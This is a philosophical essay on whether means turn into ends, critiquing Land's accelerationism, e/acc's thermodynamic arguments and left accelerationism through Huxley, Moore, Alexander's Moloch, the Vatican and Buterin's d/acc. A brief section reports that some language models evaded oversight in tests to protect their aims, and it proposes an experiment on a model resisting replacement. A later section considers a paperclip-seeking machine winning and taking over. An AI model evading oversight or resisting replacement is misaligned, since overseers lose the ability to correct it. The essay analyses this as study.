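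Natural selection has no such opponent, so it can separate a taste from its usefulness only in situations that creatures live through for long enough to affect who leaves descendants. Our ancestors hardly ever faced situations in which sex was reliably separate from reproduction, so selection had little opportunity to replace the desire for one with a desire for the other. That may have changed now that contraception is common. If people who want children for their own sake have more of them and pass on that desire, it will slowly become more common. An end that stops being useful can therefore last a long time, but we shouldn't assume that selection will never change it.

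### Language models

Language models should be easier to question than a network that collects keys, because we can tell them things. In tests, some models have evaded oversight when doing so would protect their current aims from change.

Behaviour like this doesn't show that a model values its aims, or its own survival, the way the miser values his hoard. It may be reasoning as Gandhi does about the pill. Or it may dread being altered because it learned from human writing, which is full of people who don't want to die or be brainwashed. It might also be playing the part of a threatened machine because the test resembles a story about one.

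An experiment could separate some of these explanations by taking away the end, as psychologists did with the rats and their pellets. Suppose a model is helping a charity plan vaccinations and learns that its operators will replace it tomorrow with another model that will do the job at least as well. If it wants to keep running only for the sake of the vaccinations, it should hand over its notes. If it still tries to avoid replacement, despite having good reason to believe what it was told, that would be some evidence that it wants to keep running for its own sake. The evidence would be stronger if the model did the same when the experimenters changed the story, the wording and the aim.

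Even a clear result wouldn't confirm Land's account of where a model's desire to stay switched on came from. The model might have learned in training that staying switched on helped it finish its tasks, then kept the desire after that reason had gone. Or it might have absorbed a human attachment to life from its training text, whether or not staying switched on was ever useful to it. To tell these apart, researchers would have to train similar models on the same text and give only some of them tasks in which staying switched on was useful.

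### Losing by one per cent

The experiments so far study how ends arise, so they don't directly test the exhaustion claim when it is read as a claim about which ends can last. By 2026 some of Land's defenders had stopped claiming that a brilliant mind can't have a silly goal, and they agreed that intelligence wouldn't make a machine kind. They based their case on competition instead.

They point out that a claw or a shell helps an animal in one way of life, whereas intelligence helps in nearly all. Among minds that compete and improve themselves, those that aim directly at becoming more capable should outgrow those that also have some unrelated aim. In the long run, therefore, the only final value left would be capability, which is a means to every other end.

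Critics objected that this doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, since even the strong form is about which minds someone could build, not which ones competition favours. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the argument about competition. People's ends could still be bound to lose, even if someone could in principle design a mind that shared them.

The argument has some force because small disadvantages add up. Suppose one type of agent doubles in number every generation. Another type spends a little of what it has on music, and grows 1% more slowly, so that it multiplies by 1.98. After *n* generations, the ratio between them has shifted by

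(2 ÷ 1.98)ⁿ

which is about 2.7 when *n* is 100 and more than 20,000 when *n* is 1,000. If they began in equal numbers, the musicians make up about 27% of the population after 100 generations. After 1,000 there is one musician for every 23,000 or so of the others.

If there is still room for everybody, there are far more musicians than at the start. But if space or energy runs short, and each type gets a share in proportion to its numbers, very little will be left for music.

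The calculation assumes that the musicians play now. Suppose instead that they spend every hour on growth, as the others do, and plan to build concert halls when growing is no longer urgent. Then they also double each generation, the ratio stays at 1 however large *n* becomes, and only bad luck can remove them. Selection acts on what agents do, so it can't favour an agent that values growth for its own sake over one that values it only as a means, as long as both grow equally fast.

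Land's defenders might say that an end has no effect if the agent always postpones it. If the competition never lets up, the musicians never play a note. This is a serious objection, but the musicians' end is still real in the ordinary sense that it explains why they are growing and would determine what they did if the pressure eased. It could also affect their choices before then. If two ways of growing were equally fast and one of them preserved old recordings, they would choose that one.

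The reply also works better for patient planners than for people. Nobody can put off playing the violin for a thousand generations, and a species can't decide to put it off for its descendants. People spend time on music, jokes and friendship now, so selection could act on those ends if they were a net cost. It is hard to say whether they are, because friendship and music may also help people cooperate.

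Land's defenders argue from human history that intelligence changes simple drives, since an old urge to see what lies over the next hill has led people to build telescopes and rockets. They are right, and this counts against the idea that a clever mind will keep its first goals exactly as they were. But the same urges have also led people to write novels, build cathedrals and devote themselves to chess, sometimes at the expense of their careers. If ends develop this way as minds improve, they seem to become more varied rather than narrowing to survival and growth.

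### The cost of keeping a goal

The musicians can match their rivals only if keeping their love of music while they wait takes no extra work. Land's defenders think it must take some, because of the problem Taylor raised about carrying old values over into a new picture of the world. A rival without an old goal to carry over would have less to do, and even a tiny advantage might decide the outcome over enough generations.

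How much this matters depends on how the effort of keeping the goal grows. Suppose the effort per generation is fixed at 1% of the agent's starting capacity, and that its capacity doubles each generation. The effort then takes 1% of its capacity in the first generation, 0.5% in the second, 0.25% in the third, and so on. These losses add up to about 2% even if the race lasts forever, so the agent stays only slightly behind.

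Suppose instead that the problem gets harder in proportion to the size of the mind, so that it always takes 1% of the agent's capacity. Then the loss compounds, and after 1,000 generations the agent has fallen behind by a factor of more than 20,000. Land's defenders need something like this second pattern, but they haven't given a good reason to expect it. It seems unlikely for a goal such as making paperclips, since keeping track of paperclips shouldn't get proportionally harder for a bigger mind.

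A mind devoted to becoming more intelligent, the goal Land's defenders favour, also has to decide what that means as its picture of the world changes. It might become better at proofs, at predicting the weather or at winning wars, and these aims could conflict. Land's defenders can say that competition will settle this, because minds that misunderstand intelligence will lose. But then the minds depend on competition to correct them, and their mistakes harm them along the way.

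A less obvious danger for the musicians is that their goal may change without anyone noticing. If an agent makes a copy of itself with faulty eyesight, the copy will do badly and the fault will tend to disappear. But if the fault replaces its love of music with a desire to build fountains, the copy will grow just as fast. Selection neither removes nor protects the original goal, so after many rounds of copying, the descendants might have many different goals, all put off until later.

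They could prevent this by checking each copy against the original, and like the realistic agents described earlier, they have a motive to do so. Checking would take some effort, which should be counted with the other resources they use. If they became careless about it, the copies would develop a variety of ends, which the exhaustion claim doesn't predict.

Land's defenders have a better argument from the limited bird than from the effort of translation. A musician who values learning only as a means has to work out each time whether it will help. If she can't see far enough ahead, she may neglect research that turns out to be decisive, while a rival who loves learning pursues it anyway. Selection would then favour minds that value learning for itself. But the musician could also come to love learning and still love music, just as the bird did best with a strong taste for novelty and a weak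 one for worms. Showing that competition adds some of the basic drives to an agent's ends therefore doesn't show that it leaves only those drives.

### If somebody wins

All of this assumes that the competition continues. Some people who fear a machine with a worthless goal think it won't, because one agent may get far enough ahead to stop all the others from competing. Its goal would only have to last until the agent won, rather than survive a thousand generations of selection.

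Over 20 generations, a type that grows 1% more slowly than its rival loses only about 18% of its share relative to that rival. A head start, a lucky discovery or a better hiding place could easily outweigh that. So if the competition is short, a machine that wants paperclips has nearly as good a chance of winning as one that wants only to grow, and if it wins, it can then make as many paperclips as it wants.

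Land's defenders admit that this could happen, but they argue that the winner would still need intelligence to repair itself, watch for threats it doesn't yet understand, and keep control of any machines it sent far away. They also doubt that a mind clever enough to defeat every rival would never notice that its own goal was an accident of training.

The winner would certainly still need intelligence, but it could need intelligence without valuing it as an end, just as a bank needs guards though guarding isn't its purpose. If security took a tenth of the winner's resources, it could use the rest to make paperclips, and no rival would be left to take advantage. The winner also needn't give up a goal when it notices that the goal was an accident. Plenty of people know that they love their home town only because they happened to grow up there, and they still love it.

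The harder problem for the winner is competition among its own parts. If it sends out machines that copy themselves, and some copies put growth ahead of paperclips, those copies will tend to spread, and the old contest will start again inside the winner. Animals face a similar problem when a cell divides too fast and can outgrow its neighbours. Their bodies have ways of stopping or killing such cells, which usually work for decades, and cancer develops when they fail. A machine that could compare every copy with the original might do much better, but over millions of years and great distances even a very small failure rate might be too high.

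## How accelerationists and their critics use these positions

Even if every purpose other than growth dies out over enough generations, it would still be unclear what anyone alive today should do about it. Some accelerationists infer that people should help the process along. Land thinks people's opinions will make no difference, and accelerationists on the left want to use the process for their own ends.

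### Capital as its own purpose

Benjamin Noys coined the word "accelerationism" as a criticism. He applied it to French writers of the 1970s who wanted, as e-flux quotes him, to crash through the limits of capitalism by turning it against itself. Land keeps the speed and drops the hope that something better lies on the other side. The shortest version of his argument comes from Land (2017), in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*. It goes roughly like this:

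1. Commerce and industry stimulate each other in a loop of positive feedback. Trade pays for better machines, and better machines give people more to trade.
2. The loop serves nothing beyond itself, so "Its only purpose is itself."
3. As the loop speeds up, people have less and less time to decide what to do about it.
4. Anything that could keep social change accelerating would itself be capital, so nobody can have the acceleration without the capitalism.
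5. So people can't hold capital to human ends.

The second step is too quick. A forest fire also feeds itself, because its heat dries the next tree, which burns and gives off more heat. The fire serves nothing beyond itself, but we don't infer that it burns for its own sake. Land has some evidence that capitalism is different. Non.copyriot's *Nick Land`s Teleoplexia and Capital* describes his claim that technological resources go increasingly to improving production rather than to consumption. But, as with the bakers and their ovens, this is evidence of where the money goes, not of what anybody values. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration* argues that Land identifies real tendencies in capitalism, but that contradictions in his philosophy give us reason to doubt that capital has become independent of human beings.

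Land makes the fourth step true by definition, since he says that whatever consistently feeds acceleration will "by essence" be capital. During the Second World War, the American government set the goal of mass-producing penicillin, and paid and coordinated rival companies to do it. In only about three years, penicillin went from treating a handful of patients to treating the wounded of the Normandy landings. If Land doesn't count this as capital, the fourth step is false. If he does, he can no longer rule out governments speeding up technology for public ends.

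His third step is better supported. A parliament that takes five years to regulate a product that changes every year will always be regulating an old version. But people have sometimes slowed a profitable industry. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and later to phase them out. How much capitalism accelerates is also disputed. According to *notes towards an accelerationist theology*, Land's former colleague Mark Fisher thought Land had overlooked how strongly capitalism holds things in place. The essay cites the few companies that now dominate the internet as an example.

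### The will of the universe

In May 2022, someone calling himself Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, on Twitter, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. Bankless identifies him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the AI company Extropic. Effective accelerationism's name both borrows from effective altruism and mocks it.

Land starts from capital, whereas Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, start from physics. Their argument depends on two terms. *Free energy* is energy that can do work, and *entropy* is roughly a measure of disorder. In outline:

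1. Futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy are exponentially more likely than others.
2. Evolution, intelligence and capitalism are all forms of this process.
3. Open competition is better than central control at finding and using energy.
4. People have a reason to further whatever the process makes more likely.
5. So they should speed up technology and the spread of intelligence, and oppose attempts to slow them down.

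Jezos and bayeslord don't argue for the fourth step. They call it following the "will of the universe" and speak of having faith in the process. One reader replied under the essay with a story about a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but refuses. The doctor says it is the will of the universe that her body return its nutrients to the soil. He spends the rest of the appointment explaining the chemistry of nitrogen, which could be correct without justifying his refusal.

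For the third step, they cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. Suppose half of a population doubles each generation and the other half triples, so the average fitness is 2.5. After one generation, the triplers make up three-fifths of the population and the average is 2.6, although neither type has changed. If everyone had multiplied by 2.5, the average would have stayed at 2.5.

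The theorem gives planners a reason to value variety, since a population with no variety can't adapt in this way. But fitness here means only the rate at which something multiplies, so tumour cells can be very fit. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* has better arguments against central control: officials work with crude models of a complicated economy, information decays as it moves up a hierarchy, and corruption at the top does more damage than corruption elsewhere. These are familiar reasons for preferring markets, and they don't depend on entropy.

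### Technology for chosen ends

In 2013 the website Critical Legal Thinking published Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams's *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics*. They accuse Land of confusing speed with acceleration. In their view, capitalism moves fast along a track it never leaves, whereas real acceleration would include steering. Their argument has these premises:

1. Capitalism developed modern technology but now confines it to narrow ends.
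2. People can turn the existing factories, networks and economic models to other ends.
3. People can decide together what those ends should be.

They conclude that the left should speed up technological development and control its direction. To support the first premise, they note that in 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes expected capitalism to bring a three-hour working day. Instead, they say, work has spread into the rest of life, while companies fight over patents and sell slightly better gadgets. To support the second, they cite Project Cybersyn, an attempt to run Chile's economy with the help of computers. They admit that it failed and blame the politics and technology of the time. They may be right about the cause, but a failed project is weak evidence that a larger one would succeed.

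Srnicek and Williams want less work because they think everyone wants it. Unlike Land and e/acc, they don't look for a goal in any natural or economic tendency. They also deny that technology will save us without political action.

Land replies that Srnicek and Williams's distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration is "wholly artificial". *Critique of Accelerationism* reports an objection from the left by Franco Berardi, who argues that acceleration only makes capital stronger and recommends ironic detachment, art and therapy instead. Both objections are about whether redirecting technology would work, but the manifesto's third premise is a harder problem. Srnicek and Williams define real democracy by its goal, "collective self-mastery", rather than by voting or discussion, and they allow some room for secrecy and exclusion. If half a country wants a shorter working week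 and the other half wants to settle Mars, which the manifesto also encourages people to dream about, the goal of self-mastery doesn't determine which to do first. If the method of deciding matters so little, whoever is in charge will probably decide.

The movement didn't last long. Land wrote in 2017 that it had turned back into ordinary socialism. *notes towards an accelerationist theology* dates the movement's effective end to Donald Trump's election in 2016 and Mark Fisher's death the next year. By 2025, the essay says, the most visible accelerationists were e/acc's young AI engineers in San Francisco, and the Financial Times was describing Land as an influence on Trump's new administration.

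### What England's physics shows

E/acc takes its physics from Jeremy England, who studies how matter organises itself when energy flows through it. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, asks how much heat a bacterium has to give off in order to divide. At the start there is one bacterium in a broth, and twenty minutes later there are two. In principle the film could run backwards, with one of the two falling apart into the food that made it. England proves that

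βQ + ΔS + ln *P* ≥ 0

where *Q* is the average heat the process gives off, β is one divided by the temperature (in suitable units), ΔS is the change in entropy inside the system, and *P* is the chance that things would run backwards in the same length of time. Since *P* is less than 1, its logarithm is negative, and the other two terms have to make up for it. If *P* is 1 in 22,000, for example, ln *P* is about −10, so βQ and ΔS must add up to at least 10. The harder something is to undo, the more entropy it has to produce.

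For the gut bacterium *E. coli*, *P* is extremely small. About 1.6 billion chemical bonds hold its proteins together, and England assumes each bond would last about 600 years if left alone. He estimates that this irreversibility requires at least 75 units of heat per bond, and that putting the materials in order adds at most 10 more. A real *E. coli* gives off about 220 units per bond, less than three times the minimum.

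*Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) rederives England's relation by a different method and says it rests on serious physical ideas. But the relation only gives the least heat a process must give off. An airliner must burn tonnes of fuel to cross the Atlantic, and a supersonic one burns more, but nobody flies in order to burn fuel. If anything, England admires the bacterium for giving off so little heat.

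His comparison of RNA and DNA also fits badly with the idea that more heat is better. One reaction that copies RNA must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole to double the RNA every hour, and it releases about 10. DNA lasts far longer, so the same reaction would have to release at least 16 to copy it at the same speed, which it can't do. This higher heat requirement keeps DNA from copying itself as fast.

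England adds that atoms don't come labelled as parts of a "self". An observer has to decide which arrangements count as copies before we can say that something has copied itself. So we can't infer from the physics what there should be more of, whether bacteria, people or companies.

A later paper comes closer to what e/acc needs. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, compare two states that a system might end up in while an outside force keeps supplying it with energy. They find that

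ln(*P*₁ ÷ *P*₂) = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln *R* + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Here *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the chances of the two outcomes, and each Δ is the first outcome's value minus the second's. Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as the outcome. *R* is the chance that the system goes back the way it came, which is higher when there are fewer barriers. Ψ is the average heat given off along the way, and Φ is a correction that grows when the heat varies a lot between routes.

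The e/acc argument relies on Ψ and leaves out the other terms. Suppose two outcomes have equal values of Ω and *R*. The first has a Ψ of 12 and a Φ of 10, and the second has a Ψ of 5 and a Φ of 1. Since (12 − 5) − (10 − 1) = −2, the second outcome is about seven times as likely, even though it gives off less than half the heat. Perunov and colleagues expect matter to settle into shapes that absorb and give off energy *reliably*, other things being equal, and they say explicitly that they do not expect driven systems to maximize average dissipation.

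In their simplest model, a particle sits in the middle of three hollows, with equal barriers to its left and right. An outside force then makes the left-hand hollow and the barrier in front of it rise and fall together. When the barrier is low, the particle can easily hop left, and because the hollow beyond is low too, it gives off heat as it drops in. If the barrier is normally ten times the typical energy of thermal jostling, the particle is about 148 times as likely to hop left as right when the left barrier is at its lowest. The particle goes left because the barrier is low, though someone who measured only the heat might think it was looking for ways to release it. Perunov and colleagues also note that much of the heat in driven systems comes from cycling repeatedly through the same states.

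Other work weakens the connection further. *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (2017) models the feedback that keeps a sense organ's activity near its proper level. In the model, the feedback worked best at an intermediate rate of dissipation, and accuracy did not correlate with dissipation in general. *Least Rattling Feedback from Strong Time-scale Separation* (2017) studies systems in which slow-moving parts settle where fast-moving parts jostle them least. Such a state can absorb a lot of outside energy, but stability and dissipation don't rise together in any simple way.

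None of these equations contains anything about what is worth doing. Taylor remarks that life is about reducing entropy locally, not increasing it, but suspects that either slogan simplifies the purpose of life too early. A fridge cools the milk and warms the kitchen, and the kitchen gains more entropy than the milk loses, but the fridge's purpose is still to cool the milk. If people had a duty to produce entropy, burning down a forest would be an easy way to do some good. Jezos and bayeslord want thriving civilisations, so they must value civilisation for some reason other than the entropy it produces.

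England hasn't encouraged cosmic readings of his work. He is an observant Jew, and Jewish Review of Books' *Torah and the Thermodynamics of Life* notes that when Dan Brown used his research in a novel, he complained that Brown had misunderstood what it implied for religion.

### Huxley's garden

Victorian writers had much the same dispute about evolution. Herbert Spencer argued in *The Data of Ethics* (1879) that more evolved conduct is better conduct. By "more evolved" he meant that it makes life longer and fuller, and he expected evolution to lead towards peaceful cooperation. He also opposed state relief for the poor, partly because he thought it interfered with a natural process that did good in the long run.

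Thomas Huxley was one of Darwin's fiercest defenders, but in his lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893) he rejected the inference from evolution to ethics. He pointed out that "fittest" means only best suited to the conditions, so if the northern hemisphere grew cold enough, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. Evolution produced both kindness and cruelty, and it can explain how we came to have each, but not why one is better. Huxley concluded that a society improves morally by combating the "cosmic process", not by imitating it.

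A year later Huxley compared society to a garden. Left alone, the plot would go back to weeds. The gardener pulls them up, waters the seedlings and protects plants that would soon die outside the wall. Huxley admitted that the gardener evolved too, so gardening is as natural as weeds. But his argument survives, because if both are natural, "follow nature" doesn't tell us which side to take. A commenter on *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)* imagined a hard-line follower who thinks that entropy is the universe's true goal and that people rebelled against it when they developed desires for love and friendship. But the universe produced these rebels too, just as evolution produced the gardener.

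In *Principia Ethica*, Moore objects to Spencer's logic. Spencer also said that life is good only if it brings more pleasure than pain, and Moore couldn't tell whether his standard was pleasure or being more evolved. If it was pleasure, then being more evolved is at most a sign that some conduct will produce pleasure, and we would have to check whether the sign is reliable. If it was being more evolved, Spencer needed to show that this is good, and he hadn't. As the example of water and H₂O showed, Moore didn't prove that goodness can't be a natural property, but even someone who thinks it is one needs evidence that the property is being more evolved.

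The same question is awkward for e/acc. Jezos and bayeslord write warmly about carrying "the light of consciousness/intelligence" to the stars. If that is what they want, physics can at most help them work out how to get it. They say there is no need to worry about filling the galaxy with unconscious machines, because such machines would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage. But England's equations don't include consciousness, so this claim is a lot to take on trust if consciousness is what they hope to save.

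### If it is only a prediction

Accelerationists have a good reply to Huxley and Moore. They say that they were never talking about what is good, only predicting that acceleration will win, and that anyone distressed by this has a complaint about the world rather than their argument. Land often writes in this spirit. He says that accelerationism in its colder forms "tends to laugh" when people finally decide that they have to do something.

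If that is all they claim, the charge of confusing facts with values fails. But in making this reply, they also give up most of their advice. Helping, like buying the concert ticket, is worth something only if it makes the end more likely. If acceleration will win whatever anyone does, helping can't make it more likely to win, so helping is as pointless as resisting.

An accelerationist might answer that help would at least bring the result sooner. It would, but that is better only if the result is welcome. All of a doctor's patients will eventually die, and no one takes this as a reason for doctors to hurry their deaths. A treatment that gives someone ten more years is worth having, and so is a ten-year delay in losing something people love.

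In practice nobody knows that resistance is hopeless, and a small chance of success can be enough to justify it. Suppose that seeking an international agreement takes effort worth 5 and has a 2% chance of saving something worth 1,000. The attempt has an expected value of 20, so people should make it. If the chance is only 0.1%, the expected value is 1, and they should use their time for something else. Land's predictions could therefore give people a reason to abandon particular campaigns, but only if he showed that the chances of success are very low and not merely discouraging.

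Predictions of acceleration can still support some practical advice. A seaside town that expects the sea to rise can build a wall or move the school inland. Someone who expects AI companies to take over most of the economy might buy shares in them while wishing the takeover wouldn't happen. This advice is about how to get what you already want in a world you didn't choose, so it supports promoting acceleration only if you like where it leads or hope to benefit from it.

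The shareholder's reasoning is more worrying, because each person who joins the likely winner to be safe makes it more likely to win. They may all end up with something none of them wanted.

### The fish farmers

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander described traps of this kind in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), named after a god to whom people sacrificed their children. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. The waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month. A filter stops the waste but costs $300 a month. If everyone runs a filter, each farm earns $700. If one owner then disconnects his, he earns $999 and everyone else earns $699. Others copy him, and once 400 farms have no filter, he earns $600, less than the $700 he made when everyone ran one. If nobody runs a filter, nobody earns anything.

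The farmers all still want what they wanted before, but competition has left them without it. Alexander accepts much of what Land says about where competition leads, and he doesn't look for purposes outside nature either. But he thinks our values are worth defending even though they are accidents of evolution, so he draws the opposite conclusion, that people should coordinate so nobody has to give up what they care about to keep up.

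For the fish farmers this is fairly easy. A farmer always gains $299 by disconnecting a filter, so a $300 fine would deter it if inspectors caught every offender. It is much harder when the competitors are countries and no inspector has authority over all of them. Alexander's long-term answer is a superintelligent machine that shares human values and is strong enough to stop anyone from undercutting those values. He calls it a Gardener, which recalls Huxley's garden analogy.

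He therefore doesn't oppose technology, and the machine he hopes for would be among the most powerful things anyone had built. The e/acc complaint about corruption at the top applies fully to that machine, because if the Gardener's values were slightly wrong, there would be no other gardens. The complaint applies much less to an inspector on a lake, whom the farmers can dismiss.

### God on both sides

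In January 2025 the Vatican published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence. It praises technology as a use of God-given gifts, and says we should judge both the ends people pursue with AI and the means they use by whether they respect human dignity and serve the common good. It holds that a machine can produce the results of thinking, but that human intelligence belongs to a whole person who has a body, lives with others and seeks what is true and good. The note also warns that people may start to treat AI as a substitute for God and become enslaved to their own work.

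That warning is close to Land's reversal of means and ends, except that the Vatican considers the reversal a sin. The Vatican can admit that people come to live for their tools, as the miser lives for his money, and still say they are mistaken, because in its view the true end of human life doesn't depend on what people pursue. Readers who don't believe in God may not accept this reason, though they could accept much of the practical advice.

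In a November 2025 message, Pope Leo XIV said that technological innovation can be a way of taking part in God's act of creation. He added that every design choice expresses a view of what human beings are. A believer could take the message as a reason both to build more and to think carefully about what to build.

Some Christians, such as the investor Peter Thiel, go further. In interviews and lectures in 2025, Thiel argued that the Antichrist would probably come to power by talking constantly about the end of the world and promising to prevent it by controlling science. He therefore fears a worldwide authority strong enough to stop dangerous technology. The argument has some force even for people who don't believe in the Antichrist, because frightened people do give rulers powers they later regret. But an argument against tyranny gives little reason to oppose a safety test. Tyrants can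 also exploit the fear of foreign rivals, which accelerationists often appeal to.

*notes towards an accelerationist theology* suggests that Land's refusal to let ethics limit philosophy brings him nearer to the Christianity he despises, in which suffering is a necessary part of the history of salvation. Christians have usually denied that God's ability to bring good out of disaster gives anyone permission to cause one. In his letter to the Romans, Paul asks whether people should go on sinning so that there will be more grace, and answers that they certainly should not.

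### Choosing what to speed up

Most of these writers discuss technology as if it could only be sped up or slowed down as a whole. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to this in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He thinks technology has done enormous good and that delaying it has often led to deaths, but that superintelligent AI could be an exception. He proposes speeding up the technologies that make defence easier than attack, and calls this "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic.

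Buterin's examples include better vaccines, cleaner indoor air, software that is harder to break into, and tools that help people check what they read. If cleaner air makes it harder for any virus to spread, it protects a city from viruses that come from laboratories as well as from bats, without giving a world government the power to inspect every laboratory. His proposal therefore answers part of Thiel's worry and part of Alexander's. It also requires very little philosophy, because he appeals to ends that most people share, such as staying alive and not living under a dictator, and doesn't claim that the nature of the universe supports his proposal.

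Defence is hard to tell from attack. A program that finds weaknesses in software helps both the company that wants to fix them and the thief who wants to exploit them, and the thief may be quicker. Some defences also take years to build, while an attack needs to work only once. Buterin came to think that defence might not be enough. In a second essay, in January 2025, he suggested that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two if things became dangerous enough. Whoever controlled those cuts would be very powerful, so decentralisation doesn't entirely avoid the problem of control.

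### Where the camps stand

| Camp | Can a means become an end? | Do purposes have a source outside nature? | Stance on technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Yes, and in nature no end began in any other way | No | It is escaping human control, and trying to hold it back is stupid |
| Jezos and bayeslord | No stated view, though they explain intelligence as a means and then want more of it | They appeal to physics | Speed it up and let competition direct it |
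| Srnicek and Williams | No stated view, though they complain that people now serve growth | They don't appeal to one | Speed it up under common control |
| Alexander | Competition can make people give up every end for the means of winning | He doesn't appeal to one | Coordinate, and build AI that protects human values |
| The Vatican | Yes, when people make an idol of a tool | Yes, God | Develop it in the service of people |
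| Thiel | Not part of his argument | Yes, God | Speed it up, and fear those who would stop it |
| Buterin | No stated view | He doesn't appeal to one | Speed up defence, and be ready to slow AI |

Land and the Vatican agree that people come to live for what they once used as tools. The Vatican calls this idolatry, while Land says it is stupid to resist. Their disagreement about God doesn't fully explain why they take opposite sides on technology, because Thiel believes in God and wants technology to advance faster, while Alexander doesn't look for a purpose above nature and wants someone to be able to stop the race.

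People who give the same answers to both questions can still disagree about acceleration. For example, two sisters might both agree with Land. One has a son with an illness that no doctor can treat, and she wants every laboratory in the world to hurry. The other lives near one of the laboratories and may want it to slow down because she has read its safety record.
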